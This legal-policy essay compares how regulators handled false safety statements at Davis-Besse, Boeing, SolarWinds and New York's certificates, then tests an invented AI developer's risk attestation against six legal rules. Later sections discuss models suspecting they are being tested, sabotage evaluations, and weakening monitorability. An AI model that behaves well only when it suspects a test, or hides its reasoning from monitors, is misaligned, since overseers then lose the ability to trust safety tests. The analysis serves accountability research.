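The Davis-Besse nuclear plant is on Lake Erie near Toledo, Ohio. A steel lid 6.5 inches thick, called the reactor head, covers its reactor. Sixty-nine tubes, called nozzles, pass through the head so that operators can raise and lower the control rods. The cooling water contains boric acid, which corrodes ordinary steel if it leaks. Workers could see the nozzles only during refueling, by pushing a camera through small holes around the base of the head. Earlier leaks had left piles of dried acid that blocked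 much of the view.

In early 2001, operators of a similar plant in South Carolina found cracks running around some of their nozzles. A crack like that can let a nozzle shoot out of the head and coolant escape through the hole. On August 3, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) told high-risk plants to inspect every nozzle by December 31 or justify waiting. It also asked them to describe their inspections over the previous four years, including anything that had limited the view. The plants had to answer in writing, under oath or affirmation.

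FirstEnergy Nuclear Operating Company wanted to keep running Davis-Besse until it refueled the plant in spring 2002. According to the Department of Justice's *Deferred Prosecution Agreement* (2006) with the company, FirstEnergy staff had estimated that an outage starting in January would last 45 days instead of 34 and require more spending on replacement power. In five letters in autumn 2001, the company argued that its past inspections supported continued operation. The NRC eventually let the plant run until February 16, 2002.

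The inspection that followed found five cracked nozzles and, near them, a football-sized cavity where acid had eaten through the head. Only a stainless steel lining about a third of an inch thick held back the water there, which was at roughly 2,000 pounds per square inch. Workers discovered the cavity by chance when one of the cracked nozzles moved. The NRC had asked mainly about cracks, but honest answers about the acid would probably have led the agency to the cavity sooner.

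### A risk estimate that depended on an old video

The company justified waiting with a calculation in which its engineers assumed that the nozzles were sound in May 1996, when workers had supposedly inspected nearly all of them. In the worst case, a crack that started then would become dangerous in seven and a half years, in late 2003, about a year and a half after the planned shutdown in April 2002. But if nobody had checked the nozzles properly in 1996, a crack could have started earlier. One that began in October 1994 would have reached a dangerous size by April 2002.

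Workers had filmed the inspections, so prosecutors could compare the letters with the videos. The table gives the government expert's count, taken from *United States v. Geisen*, a 2010 Sixth Circuit decision that NRC lawyers attached to a filing (NRC 2010).

| Year | Nozzles the company said workers had viewed | Nozzles visible on the video | Nozzles visible clearly enough for the NRC's 2001 standard |
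|---|---|---|---|
| 1996 | 65 of 69 | 51 | 28 |
| 1998 | 50 of 69 | 43 | 18 |
| 2000 | 45 of 69 | 23 | 5 |

The letters said that workers had "viewed" the nozzles, not that they had examined them to the NRC's new standard, so the last column doesn't prove that anyone lied. The gap between the first two counts is harder to explain, especially for 2000, where the company claimed to have viewed almost twice as many nozzles as the expert could see.

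People inside the company knew that the inspections had been poor. Prasoon Goyal, the engineer who ran the 1996 inspection, wrote at the time that he had seen only 50 to 60 percent of the head. In 2001 he questioned a draft in which another engineer, Andrew Siemaszko, claimed that workers had inspected 95 percent of the nozzles. Siemaszko changed this to a "majority", and then to 90 percent when a colleague asked what "majority" meant. Goyal later testified that he was uncomfortable approving the first letter because it misrepresented how thorough the inspections were, but that he eventually signed it.

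Goyal signed a "green sheet", an internal cover page on which employees approved a letter before the company sent it. It served as a sub-certification, a statement a subordinate signs to support what a senior officer signs. A senior officer reading the sheet would have seen Goyal's approval but not his doubts.

The fifth letter included a risk assessment which concluded that the chance of damage to the reactor core was acceptably low. The analyst who wrote it had assumed that the 1996 inspection was as complete as the company claimed, and the engineer who had carried out the inspection assured the analyst that it was. The analyst may well have been sincere and careful, but the estimate still rested on a false claim about how complete the inspection was.

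### The company's agreement

In January 2006, FirstEnergy signed a deferred prosecution agreement, under which prosecutors hold off on charges as long as the company keeps its promises. The company paid $28 million and admitted that the government could prove FirstEnergy employees had knowingly made false representations. The NRC had separately fined FirstEnergy $5.45 million, then the largest fine in the agency's history (NRC, 2006).

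The agreement lists four false statements, all about what employees had inspected or cleaned. One was that "the entire [reactor pressure vessel] head was inspected" in 1996. The agreement mentions the risk assessment but does not list its conclusion, that the risk was acceptable, as false. A 1996 memo and a videotape were enough to show that the four statements were false, so prosecutors didn't need the cavity or an estimate of the true chance of an accident.

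### The trials of Geisen and Siemaszko

The Department of Justice's press release *Firstenergy Nuclear Operating Company to Pay $28 Million* (2006) also announced charges against two employees, Siemaszko and David Geisen, and a contractor, Rodney Cook. Geisen managed design engineering, and the company had hired Cook to coordinate its answers. Although the company had to answer under oath, prosecutors charged the men under Section 1001, which also covers unsworn statements. Prosecutors could therefore pursue people who had drafted and approved the letters, even if they had not sworn to anything.

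The strongest charge against Geisen concerned photographs. His captions in an October 30 letter called a set of pictures "representative" of the reactor head in 1996, though they showed far less acid than the videos did. Another caption said that one pile of acid had been "verified to not be active or wet" and therefore didn't threaten the head. That caption combined a factual claim with a safety judgment, and the indictment disputed the factual claim, alleging that nobody had verified anything.

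At trial, Geisen admitted that the statements were false but said he hadn't known this and had relied on his staff. An NRC investigator testified that Geisen had told him he watched the inspection videos in August 2001. Geisen had also handled a report from 2000 in which Siemaszko blocked the reactor from restarting until workers cleaned the head. Geisen lifted the block on the ground that they would clean it, but they never finished. In October 2007 the jury acquitted Cook and convicted Geisen on three of five counts, in what the trial judge called "a close case".

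Geisen's sentence was light. He received three years of probation, four months of home confinement, 200 hours of community service and a $7,500 fine, according to the Department of Justice's *Former FirstEnergy Nuclear Operating Company Employee Sentenced for Lying* (2008).

The Sixth Circuit upheld Geisen's conviction in July 2010. The trial judge had told jurors that they could convict him for deliberate ignorance if he knew there was a high probability that the submissions were false, but not for carelessness. The appeals court thought the evidence supported a finding of deliberate ignorance. Before Siemaszko finished his table of what the videos showed, Geisen had prepared a slide saying that videos confirmed the nozzles were free of suspicious deposits. He also wrote the captions without consulting anyone who had done the inspections.

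Some of that looks more like carelessness. A year later, in *Global-Tech*, the Supreme Court required deliberate actions to avoid learning the truth, and failing to ask a colleague might not qualify. In a brief published by NACDL, an association of criminal defense lawyers, Geisen's lawyers warned that the Sixth Circuit's approach could reach thousands of mid-level managers who deal with officials every day. But the Sixth Circuit also found enough evidence that Geisen actually knew the statements were false, so his conviction didn't depend on the deliberate-ignorance theory.

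An NRC licensing board had disagreed with the jury in 2009, holding that the agency's staff had failed to prove that Geisen knew the statements were false. It set aside an order barring him from nuclear work. The disagreement is more surprising because the board applied a lower standard of proof than the jury did. One likely reason for it is that the jury could also convict him for deliberate ignorance. Decision-makers disagreed about what Geisen knew even though the evidence included photographs, videos, emails and written warnings.

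*Nuclear Regs, False Statements, and Boric Acid Corrosion* (2010), a post on a blog about the Sixth Circuit, explains that Siemaszko's separate trial also depended on intent. The jury convicted him on three counts, and Judge Julia Smith Gibbons upheld the verdict in *United States v. Siemaszko* (2010). He had blocked the restart in 2000 and had asked the company to cut larger holes so that workers could see and clean the head. Those warnings were to his credit, but they also made it hard to argue that he hadn't known how bad the inspections were. An AI safety engineer who warns her managers about a failed test and then helps write a reassuring report would have the same difficulty.

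The government sometimes described Geisen's false statements more broadly than it had charged them. In *Former FirstEnergy Nuclear Operating Company Employee Convicted for Concealing Information*, the Department of Justice said he had falsely represented past inspections as "adequate to assure safe operation". Adequacy is partly a matter of judgment, but the false statements listed in the indictment were mostly about how much of the reactor head the workers had seen, how well they had cleaned it, and whether the photographs were typical. The concealment charge was also fairly concrete, because the NRC had asked about any limits on the inspections.

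### Boeing and the 737 MAX

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed within five months in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, software called MCAS repeatedly pushed the plane's nose down. Boeing originally designed MCAS to act only in unusual high-speed maneuvers, but later extended it to much lower speeds, including those just after takeoff. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) group that decided how much training pilots needed did not learn of the extension before it published its 2017 report, which didn't mention MCAS.

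Boeing's chief technical pilot for the plane, Mark Forkner, dealt with that group. In November 2016, after a simulator session, he told a colleague in a chat that MCAS was now active at low speed and that he had "basically lied to the regulators (unknowingly)". In January 2017 he emailed an FAA official to ask them to remove MCAS from the draft report, because it operated "way outside the normal operating envelope".

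In January 2021, prosecutors charged Boeing with conspiracy to defraud the United States. The charge alleged that two employees had intentionally misled the FAA about changes to MCAS, according to the Fifth Circuit's *In re Naoise Connolly Ryan* (2026). In a deferred prosecution agreement filed the same day, Boeing admitted responsibility and agreed to pay more than $2.5 billion, most of it to compensate its airline customers.

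Prosecutors then charged Forkner with defrauding the airlines that bought the plane. His lawyers argued that Boeing's engineers had not properly told him about the change, that he had thought the simulator was malfunctioning, and that prosecutors were making him a scapegoat. In March 2022, a jury in Fort Worth acquitted him in less than two hours.

Jurors don't explain their verdicts, so nobody can be sure why they reached this one. The defendant's chat message could have helped either side, because "lied" supports the prosecution and "unknowingly" supports the defence. The best evidence against him is the email he sent in January, after the chat, but it proves a knowing lie only if he understood by then how the finished plane would behave.

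The acquittal did not undo Boeing's admission. A company may admit wrongdoing because a trial would cost more than a settlement, but a jury trying an individual must decide beyond a reasonable doubt what that person knew. An AI developer might similarly admit that its staff misled a regulator, even if prosecutors couldn't convict any of them.

Boeing's own case never reached a jury. According to the Department of Justice's official timeline, *United States v. The Boeing Company*, prosecutors declared in May 2024 that Boeing had breached the agreement by failing to run an adequate program for preventing and detecting fraud. Boeing then agreed to plead guilty, but Judge Reed O'Connor rejected the plea agreement that December. In May 2025 the two sides signed a non-prosecution agreement instead. Fortune (2025) reported that it required Boeing to pay or invest another $1.1 billion in fines, compensation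 for families, and safety and quality measures, and allowed the company to choose its own compliance consultant.

O'Connor dismissed the charge in November 2025, although he agreed with the families' lawyers that the deal "fails to secure the necessary accountability", FlightGlobal reported. The Fifth Circuit rejected the families' challenge in March 2026, holding that the law on crime victims' rights gave it no power to review the dismissal itself. The court amended its opinion in May but did not change the result. The case therefore ended by agreement between prosecutors and Boeing, and no court decided whether Boeing had told the FAA anything false.

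### SolarWinds and its security statement

SolarWinds sells network management software. In 2020, hackers widely believed to work for Russian intelligence hid malicious code in an update to its main product, Orion, which potentially gave them access to thousands of customers. The company had published a "Security Statement" on its website saying, among other things, that it limited employees' access to what their jobs required and enforced strong passwords.

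The SEC sued SolarWinds and its security chief, Timothy Brown, for fraud in October 2023. It alleged that many employees had far more access than they needed and that staff had used weak passwords, including "solarwinds123". It also quoted an internal presentation in which Brown said that the company's security left its critical assets "in a very vulnerable state".

Judge Paul Engelmayer dismissed most of the SEC's case against SolarWinds in July 2024. *SolarWinds Dismissed* (Tannenbaum, Rudawski and colleagues, 2025) recounts that he rejected claims about press releases, blog posts and podcasts as "non-actionable corporate puffery", meaning sales talk too vague for an investor to rely on. He rejected claims about the company's first announcement of the attack because they relied on hindsight. He let the SEC continue only with claims about the Security Statement, because it described specific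 access and password practices that, if the allegations were true, differed greatly from what the company did.

By that reasoning, an AI developer takes little risk under securities law by announcing that it is deeply committed to safety, but more by stating that only 40 employees can access its model's weights. This rewards vagueness, as *Omnicare* partly does. If a statute required the developer to state that "the model poses no unreasonable risk", the developer would find it harder to dismiss the statement as puffery, because a regulator would be expected to rely on it.

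The SEC's surviving claims then grew weaker. By April 2025 it had agreed in a joint statement of undisputed facts that SolarWinds did follow several practices it had described, including role-based access and enforced password complexity. But a company can have a password policy and still break it, so the remaining dispute was about how many exceptions make a general statement false. If 5 percent of accounts had weak passwords, most readers would probably accept "we enforce strong passwords", but they might not if the figure were 50 percent. A company can avoid much of this argument by stating the exceptions.

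The SEC also had to prove at least negligence. *The SEC Backs Down in Landmark Cybersecurity Enforcement Case Against SolarWinds*, a note by the law firm Morrison Foerster, calls this a high hurdle because Brown hadn't drafted the statement. The company had also published it for customers nearly a year before it sold shares to the public.

No judge ruled on whether SolarWinds' statement was false. The parties announced a settlement in July 2025, but it fell through. On November 20, the SEC dropped the case permanently, with no penalty. The SEC's *Joint Stipulation to Dismiss, and Releases* (2025) attributes this to the agency's "discretion" and says the decision doesn't necessarily reflect its view of any other case. Tannenbaum and colleagues link the dismissal to a new administration's preference for pursuing more obvious fraud, but they also think the evidence turned out better for SolarWinds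 than the SEC had alleged. Either explanation could be right, so the dismissal is weak evidence that the company told the truth.

### New York's annual cybersecurity certificates

The closest existing model for a yearly AI attestation may be a form that banks, insurers and other financial companies file with New York's Department of Financial Services, which will also oversee the RAISE Act. The department's cybersecurity regulation, which took effect in 2017, required a company's board or a senior officer to certify compliance each year. On the standard form, signers stated that they had reviewed the necessary documents and that, to the best of their knowledge, the company's cybersecurity program met the regulation's requirements.

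The statement was a hedged legal conclusion, but the department often tested it against a simple requirement. The regulation required multi-factor authentication, such as a code sent to a phone, for anyone reaching a company's internal network from outside, unless the company's security chief had approved an equivalent control in writing. In 2021 the department accused National Securities Corporation, a broker that also sold insurance, of certifying compliance for 2019 without having fully introduced either. The company paid $3 million to settle this and other charges, including one that it had failed to report two of its four security breaches.

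Carnival, the cruise company, held New York insurance licences and paid $5 million in 2022 after a series of breaches. It too had certified compliance while lacking the required authentication. The department called its certificates "improper", which doesn't accuse anyone of lying. Because the department was enforcing its own rule, it didn't have to prove what the signer believed.

Of these cases, the one against EyeMed, a vision insurance company, comes closest to penalizing bad judgment. EyeMed paid $4.5 million in 2022 after an intruder got into an email account that nine employees shared and that had a weak password. The department found that EyeMed had never done an adequate risk assessment, and that its certificates were therefore improper. People can disagree about what counts as adequate, but the department's main complaint was that EyeMed hadn't properly examined its risks, not that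 it had reached the wrong conclusion about them.

These companies all settled, so no court decided whether "to the best of my knowledge" should have protected them. Each settlement also covered several violations, so it is impossible to tell how much a company paid for the false certificate alone.

The department changed the form in 2023. A company must now file one of two documents each April. It can certify that it "materially complied" during the previous year, based on records that demonstrate this. Otherwise it must acknowledge that it did not comply, list the sections it failed to meet, describe the failures, and either give a timetable for fixing them or confirm that they have been fixed. The chief executive and the security chief must both sign, and the company must keep the supporting records for five years.

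This is a sensible change. Under the old form, an officer whose company had missed one requirement had no compliant way to say so and a strong reason to certify full compliance anyway. The acknowledgment lets her report the failure honestly, which also makes a false certificate harder to excuse. But it gives the regulator a signed list of violations, so some companies will still be tempted to decide that their failures weren't "material".

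The department has considered harsher penalties before. In 2015 it proposed requiring yearly certification of banks' systems for detecting money laundering, and warned that officers who filed "incorrect or false" certifications might face criminal penalties. It dropped the warning from the final rule in 2016, much as California's lawmakers later dropped the penalty of perjury from SB 1047.

The RAISE Act doesn't appear to require a similar yearly certificate, and only the Attorney General can sue under it, so the department couldn't simply repeat what it did to National Securities. If New York adds an AI certificate, a natural starting point would be a choice between "we materially followed our safety framework" and "we didn't, and here is where."

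### What the accusers had to prove

| Case | Fact in dispute | Safety judgment that nobody had to prove false | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Davis-Besse | How much of the reactor head workers had seen and cleaned | The reactor could safely run until spring 2002 | Company paid $28 million; two engineers convicted, contractor acquitted |
| Boeing | When MCAS could activate | Pilots needed no extra training on MCAS | Company admitted responsibility; pilot acquitted; charge dismissed |
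| SolarWinds | Who had access, and how strong the passwords were | The company's security was good enough | SEC dropped the case |
| New York certificates | Whether companies had required controls, such as multi-factor authentication | Customers' data was acceptably safe | Settlements |

In all four cases, the accusers concentrated on facts about inspections, software and controls, though EyeMed's risk assessment was a partial exception. This doesn't prove that a safety judgment can never be false in law, because prosecutors choose the charges they can prove most easily. At Davis-Besse, for example, they had a video. Without such evidence, a company might have escaped, or prosecutors might have had to test the judgment itself.

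The cases are also an unrepresentative sample, because most began after something had gone badly wrong. Investigators went back to the old inspection reports at Davis-Besse after the cavity was found, and most of the New York companies had suffered breaches. Nobody knows how many other false assurances went unnoticed because no accident or breach exposed them. Checking AI records only after an incident would be a poor plan if the incident might kill 50 people.

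The NRC also had a known total to check claims against, which an AI regulator would lack. The reactor head had 69 nozzles, so an expert could check the claim "65 of 69" by counting. There is no agreed number of dangerous things that a frontier model might do, and a developer that writes "we tested the model thoroughly for biological risks" hasn't said how much it left untested. A regulator could supply the missing total by listing the tests it expects and asking which ones the company ran on the released model, what the results were, and why it didn't run the others. An officer's answers could be false in the same way as Davis-Besse's letters.

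## A worked case: one attestation under six legal tests

Nobody in the nuclear, aviation or software cases had to decide whether an estimate of a rare catastrophe was false. An AI attestation could raise that question directly, as in the following example. The developer, its staff and its records are invented.

### The invented record

Larkhill AI is a large frontier developer. On March 1, 2027, it releases a model called Lark 4, and its chief technology officer signs this statement under penalty of perjury:

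> Lark 4 poses no unreasonable risk of catastrophic harm. The assessed yearly risk is below the company's limit of 1 in 1,000.

"Catastrophic harm" covers the same events as California's SB 53. Larkhill's published safety framework sets the limit, but doesn't explain how staff should calculate the figure they compare with it. The company's files show that:

- Five assessors separately estimated the chance that the model would contribute to a catastrophe within a year. They answered 1 in 100,000, 1 in 20,000, 1 in 10,000, 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100.
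- Staff adopted the middle figure, 1 in 10,000, as the company's estimate. Nobody wrote down why.
- Testers gave the model 1,000 simulated tasks designed to tempt it into sabotage. It never took the bait, but in 400 of the tasks it wrote that it might be in a test.
- The assessor who answered 1 in 100 sent the officer a memo. He argued that good behavior from a model that suspects a test reveals little about how it will behave in real use.

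Nobody answered the memo or ran a new test. The officer read the memo and thought it was too pessimistic. She sincerely believed both sentences of the attestation when she signed, and she mentioned neither the memo nor the model's suspicions.

### How five estimates become one number

The second sentence of the attestation sounds like simple arithmetic, but whether it is true depends on which average the reader has in mind.

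| Way of combining the five estimates | Yearly risk | Below 1 in 1,000? |
|---|---|---|
| Median (the middle estimate) | 1 in 10,000 | Yes |
| Geometric mean (the fifth root of the product) | about 1 in 4,600 | Yes |
| Mean after dropping the highest and lowest | about 1 in 2,600 | Yes |
| Mean (the sum divided by five) | about 1 in 450 | No |

The mean is more than twice the limit of 1 in 1,000. Two of the five assessors also gave figures at or above that limit.

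The case for the mean is that it gives the overall chance of a catastrophe if each assessor is equally likely to be right. Suppose there were 10,000 companies in Larkhill's position, with 2,000 facing each of the five risks. In an average year, the 2,000 with a risk of 1 in 100 would cause 20 catastrophes and the other 8,000 would cause about two. The total would be about 22, or roughly 1 for every 450 companies.

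The case for the median is that one careless assessor can't distort it. If the fifth assessor had answered 1 in 2, the mean would have jumped to 1 in 10, while the median would have stayed at 1 in 10,000. The drawback is that the median would have stayed there even if he had been right.

A reader who rejects the mean must still give the fifth assessor's figure very little chance of being right to get below the limit of 1 in 1,000. If the reader divides the remaining probability equally among the other four figures, the weighted average exceeds the limit once that chance passes about 7 percent.

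The choice of average also affects the first sentence, because "unreasonable" depends partly on the probability of harm. If a catastrophe would cost $10 billion, the expected yearly loss is $1 million using the median and about $22 million using the mean. Under Hand's formula, skipping a $5 million safeguard that removed the risk for a year would be reasonable using the median but not using the mean.

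Larkhill could defend using the median. Its defense would be much stronger if it had chosen the median before the estimates arrived and told readers it had done so.

### When a model suspects a test

A safety test is informative only if the model behaves in it roughly as it would in real use. Even if Lark 4 did so, 1,000 tasks without sabotage would show only, with 95 percent confidence, that it sabotages fewer than about 3 tasks in 1,000. A popular model might carry out millions of tasks a year, so that rate would allow thousands of acts of sabotage. The assessors who gave very low figures must have based most of their confidence on something else, such as the company's safeguards or the limits of the model's abilities.

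If Larkhill discarded the 400 tasks in which the model mentioned a test, the limit would rise only to about 5 in 1,000. The model may also have recognized some of the other 600 as tests without writing it down, which is a bigger problem. Anthropic acknowledges this in a post on its Alignment Science Blog about simulated deployments. Its researchers chose their main case studies from transcripts in which the model never mentioned being in an evaluation, but they call this "far from enough to confidently rule out subtler forms" of awareness.

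Real models show this suspicion too. The AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body, tests frontier models before their release. Its *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96 percent of cases, compared with Larkhill's invented 40 percent.

A model that suspects a test doesn't necessarily behave better because of it. Larkhill can't settle the matter by comparing the tasks in which the model voiced suspicion with the rest, because it found no sabotage in either group. It could learn more by checking how the model behaves in real use, but only after the release.

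Developers can measure voiced suspicion only while a model writes out its reasoning in a form people can read, and they may not be able to rely on that for long. AISI found that several properties that make it possible to monitor AI systems are weakening. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), the technical report behind AISI's post, adds that some are weakening faster than expected. If Larkhill's next model mentions tests in only 5 percent of tasks, it may be less suspicious, or it may just not be writing its suspicions down. An officer who wants to swear that suspicion has fallen should specify that she means *voiced* suspicion.

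A model's suspicion that it is being tested limits what a safety test can show, much as dried acid limited what inspectors could see at Davis-Besse. An officer who reports good results without mentioning that suspicion may be telling the truth, but she makes the results look more informative than they were.

### The six tests applied

Each of the six rules covers only certain statements, so the table assumes that the attestation served whatever purpose the rule requires. It also assumes that the missing information was material.

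| Rule | Assumption | Was it false or misleading? | State of mind | Likely result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Section 11 | Larkhill included it in a registration statement | Probably misleading, because of what it left out | Not required | Investors probably win against the company |
| Rule 10b-5 | Investors relied on it when they bought shares | Probably misleading, for the same reason | Uncertain: she knew about the memo but believed her conclusion | Could go either way |
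| False Claims Act | A federal contract made it a condition of payment | Depends on the court and the contract | Uncertain | Could go either way |
| Perjury | A statute authorized the oath | Probably not false; half-truths don't count | Fails: she believed it | Prosecution fails |
| Section 1001 | Larkhill sent it to a federal agency | Probably not false; concealment counts only if she had a duty to disclose | Fails: no knowing lie | Prosecution fails |
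| SB 53 | Larkhill published it | Probably misleading | None stated; good-faith exception | California's Attorney General probably wins |

Under Section 11, the first sentence is an opinion that the officer held, so it isn't untrue under *Omnicare*. The second is closer to a statement of fact, and on one reading it is true, because Larkhill had adopted a figure below the limit. But "the assessed yearly risk" suggests that the assessors roughly agreed, or at least that the result didn't depend on which average the staff chose. An investor who learned about the five estimates would probably feel misled.

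Larkhill would answer, as Genzyme did about its drug trials, that everyone knows experts disagree about such things. That argument is weaker here, because Genzyme had at least disclosed how it designed its trials, while Larkhill disclosed neither its method nor the model's suspicions. Larkhill had also picked the fifth assessor as one of five people to estimate the risk, which makes him unlike the junior lawyer in Justice Kagan's example.

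Rule 10b-5 also requires scienter, so it matters how Larkhill came to use the median. If staff had calculated the mean first, seen that it broke the limit and then switched to the median, investors would have good evidence of an intent to mislead. If Larkhill had used the median for its previous three models, the choice would look innocent. In *Tellabs v. Makor* (2007), the U.S. Supreme Court held that investors must allege facts that make a guilty explanation at least as compelling as any innocent one. Investors might not meet that standard here, since nobody at Larkhill wrote down a reason for the choice.

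The missing explanation would hurt Larkhill under SB 53, because a developer that relies on the good-faith exception probably has to prove that its statement was reasonable. The officer can show good faith, but she would have a harder time showing that she acted reasonably, because she received a specific criticism of the company's main tests and neither answered nor disclosed it.

The fifth assessor could cause the most trouble under the False Claims Act because he could bring the case himself and testify about his own estimate. In the Eleventh Circuit, his disagreement alone wouldn't make the officer's judgment false, but in the Third Circuit a jury could decide between them. He might also argue that she told a half-truth. In *Universal Health Services v. Escobar* (2016), the Supreme Court held that a claim can be fraudulent if it describes the goods or services but misleadingly leaves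 out a failure to meet a material requirement. That would help him only if the contract imposed such a requirement, for example a limit on the mean. He would still have to prove that Larkhill knew its statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was true.

The two criminal charges fail for similar reasons. The officer believed both sentences, and the second is true if "assessed risk" can reasonably mean the median. The missing memo doesn't support a perjury charge because, under *Bronston*, perjury law doesn't cover true but misleading statements. It could support a concealment charge under Section 1001 if the agency's form had asked for every estimate. In California, a prosecutor might also argue that she swore without qualification to something nobody could know, but her sincere belief is probably a defence.

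The oath adds very little in this case, because the two rules under which Larkhill is most likely to be liable, Section 11 and SB 53, don't require one.

### If the officer never saw the memo

Suppose staff gave the officer only the figure of 1 in 10,000 and kept the memo, the test records and the other estimates from her. This would help her much more than it would help Larkhill.

Under Section 11, the company is still exposed to liability, because courts applying *Omnicare* compare an opinion with the information the company had, and the memo was in its files. The officer could claim the due-diligence defence, but if she never asked how the company got its figure, the defence might fail, as it did for the outside director in *BarChris*.

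Investors suing under Rule 10b-5 would find it harder to show that she meant to mislead, so they would look instead at whoever supplied the figure. If a manager held back the memo to make the attestation look cleaner, many courts would consider his state of mind as well as hers. In a False Claims Act case, the fifth assessor could make a similar argument, or argue that the signer was reckless not to ask for the estimates behind the number.

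The criminal charges become even weaker, unless she had told her staff not to send her dissents. That could amount to wilful blindness if she thought a serious dissent probably existed. Even then, prosecutors would have to show that her statement was false, and a missing memo doesn't make it false.

SB 53 applies to the developer, so the Attorney General's case is largely unchanged. Larkhill could say its officer spoke in good faith, but it would have trouble showing that its statement was reasonable when its own staff had withheld the main objection from the person signing it.

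### If she privately doubted the conclusion

Now suppose the officer did read the memo and wrote to a colleague that evening: "He's right, it's nearer 1 in 100, and that's far too high. But we can't delay again."

The message would be close to decisive on scienter under Rule 10b-5, and Larkhill could hardly claim good faith under SB 53. The Eleventh Circuit would treat the certification as false, because she didn't hold the judgment she had certified. The message would help investors less under Section 11, because they would also have to prove that the risk was unreasonable. They would do better to rely on the missing memo.

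Perjury becomes a realistic charge, since the federal statute covers people who swear to something they don't believe. But the officer wrote "Lark 4 poses no unreasonable risk" without "I believe", so her lawyer could argue that she swore to a fact about the model and that prosecutors can't prove it false. Adding "I believe" would protect an honest signer under *Omnicare*, but it could have helped to convict this officer, because her own message would contradict what she swore.

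Even given this message, her second sentence might not count as false, because it was about the company's assessed figure. By the median, that figure was still 1 in 10,000, whatever she thought of it.

Ordinary doubt would probably not be enough for a perjury charge. If she had written "I'm only 80 percent sure about this", she would still have believed her conclusion, and none of the six rules sets a percentage at which doubt becomes disbelief. But someone who is 80 percent sure and attests without qualification can mislead people about how sure she is, which matters under the rules that cover half-truths.

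### If a catastrophe follows

In the original record, the officer was sincere. If Lark 4 contributes to a catastrophe within the year, the probability that the true risk was 1 in 100 rises from 20 percent to about 90 percent, assuming each of the five estimates was equally likely to be right beforehand. The fifth assessor then looks like the only one who understood the model.

None of this changes what the officer believed on March 1 or what was in Larkhill's files, so the analysis of falsity and scienter stays the same under all six rules. The main legal change is that there would be losses to recover. Investors would have lost money when the share price fell, and under Rule 10b-5 they could fairly easily connect that loss to the missing information, because the danger the memo described would be the one that occurred. A federal agency might have losses too. The maximum fine for a violation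 of SB 53 would still be $1 million.

In practice the catastrophe would matter a great deal, because investigators would demand the files and find the memo, and jurors would read it knowing what had happened. Larkhill couldn't dismiss the accusation as fraud by hindsight, because the memo was written before the release. It could only argue that a careful person in February might reasonably have thought the other assessors were right.

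The people who were hurt would probably sue for negligence, since they wouldn't have to prove that anyone had lied. They could still use the attestation as evidence of what Larkhill had considered before the release.

### What METR found in Anthropic's risk report

Anthropic has published a real but unsworn assessment of this kind, which mostly describes risks in words instead of numbers. Its August *Risk Report* (2026) breaks the danger from misaligned models into a series of claims, for example that severe and pervasive misalignment of an unknown kind is "very unlikely". Anthropic also lists weaknesses in its argument, including that "evaluation awareness may be more prevalent than we believe". A security blogger's summary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), notes that the company's overall rating for misalignment had risen from "very low" to "low".

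METR, an evaluation group, reviewed that part of the report in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) said their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, not because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

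That last criticism may be the most important for anyone drafting an attestation. If a company's methods would produce a rating of "low" whether or not the model was dangerous, the rating is almost no evidence of safety, even if it is right. METR's reason for agreeing also matters, because a risk that is low only because models are limited may rise as they improve.

Jurkovic and colleagues worked from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public led them to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. They describe their review as "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted any part of it, but made no redactions, and METR changed none of its conclusions in response to Anthropic's feedback.

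The review shows how much a reader's view of the evidence can depend on the unpublished part of a record. It doesn't show that Anthropic said anything false or misleading. METR agreed with the company's main conclusion, Anthropic disclosed important limits on its evidence, and developers can have good reasons to withhold examples from the public.

METR made a similar distinction in November, after a separate review for which Anthropic gave it extensive non-public data. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from models automating research was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. People can evidently agree that a risk is acceptable and still disagree about whether a model has crossed a threshold, so Larkhill's two sentences need separate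 evidence.

METR had been more critical of an earlier edition. Its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its claim that this risk was very low. A poorly supported claim can still be true, but a developer that makes one could lose the good-faith exception in SB 53.

### Facts only

Ajeya Cotra, who writes about AI risk, complains that companies don't make "structured, standardized claims about risk and safety" that outsiders can cleanly verify or falsify. She also warns, in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), that there are no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful system might try to escape human control. Better wording can't supply those methods, but it can make clear which parts of a statement somebody can check.

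Larkhill's officer could leave out the safety judgment altogether:

> We ran the released version of Lark 4 through 1,000 simulated tasks and found no sabotage. In 400 of them, it wrote that it might be in a test. Five assessors estimated the yearly risk of catastrophe at 1 in 100,000, 1 in 20,000, 1 in 10,000, 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100. I read all five estimates and the fifth assessor's memo before signing.

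Every sentence would be true or false on the day she signed it, and the company's records could show which. This version best suits an oath, because a prosecutor wouldn't have to prove anything about the size of the risk. California's vetoed SB 1047 would similarly have required developers to write safety protocols objectively enough for a third party to "readily ascertain" whether the company had followed them.

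The drawback is that nobody takes responsibility for the decision. An officer could truthfully swear to all of this while thinking the release was indefensible. Readers would have to judge the risk for themselves, and most couldn't. The officer could also mislead them by choosing which facts to include, unless a regulator specified what the form must cover.

### A belief with its basis and the dissent

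A second version puts the judgment back in and attaches the evidence against it:

> I believe that Lark 4 poses no unreasonable risk of catastrophic harm, by which I mean that its expected benefits outweigh the risk. I rely on our tests, our safeguards and the median of five estimates, 1 in 10,000. Two assessors did not put the risk below our limit of 1 in 1,000. One put it at 1 in 100 because the model often suspected it was being tested. I think he gives too little weight to our safeguards. His memo is attached.

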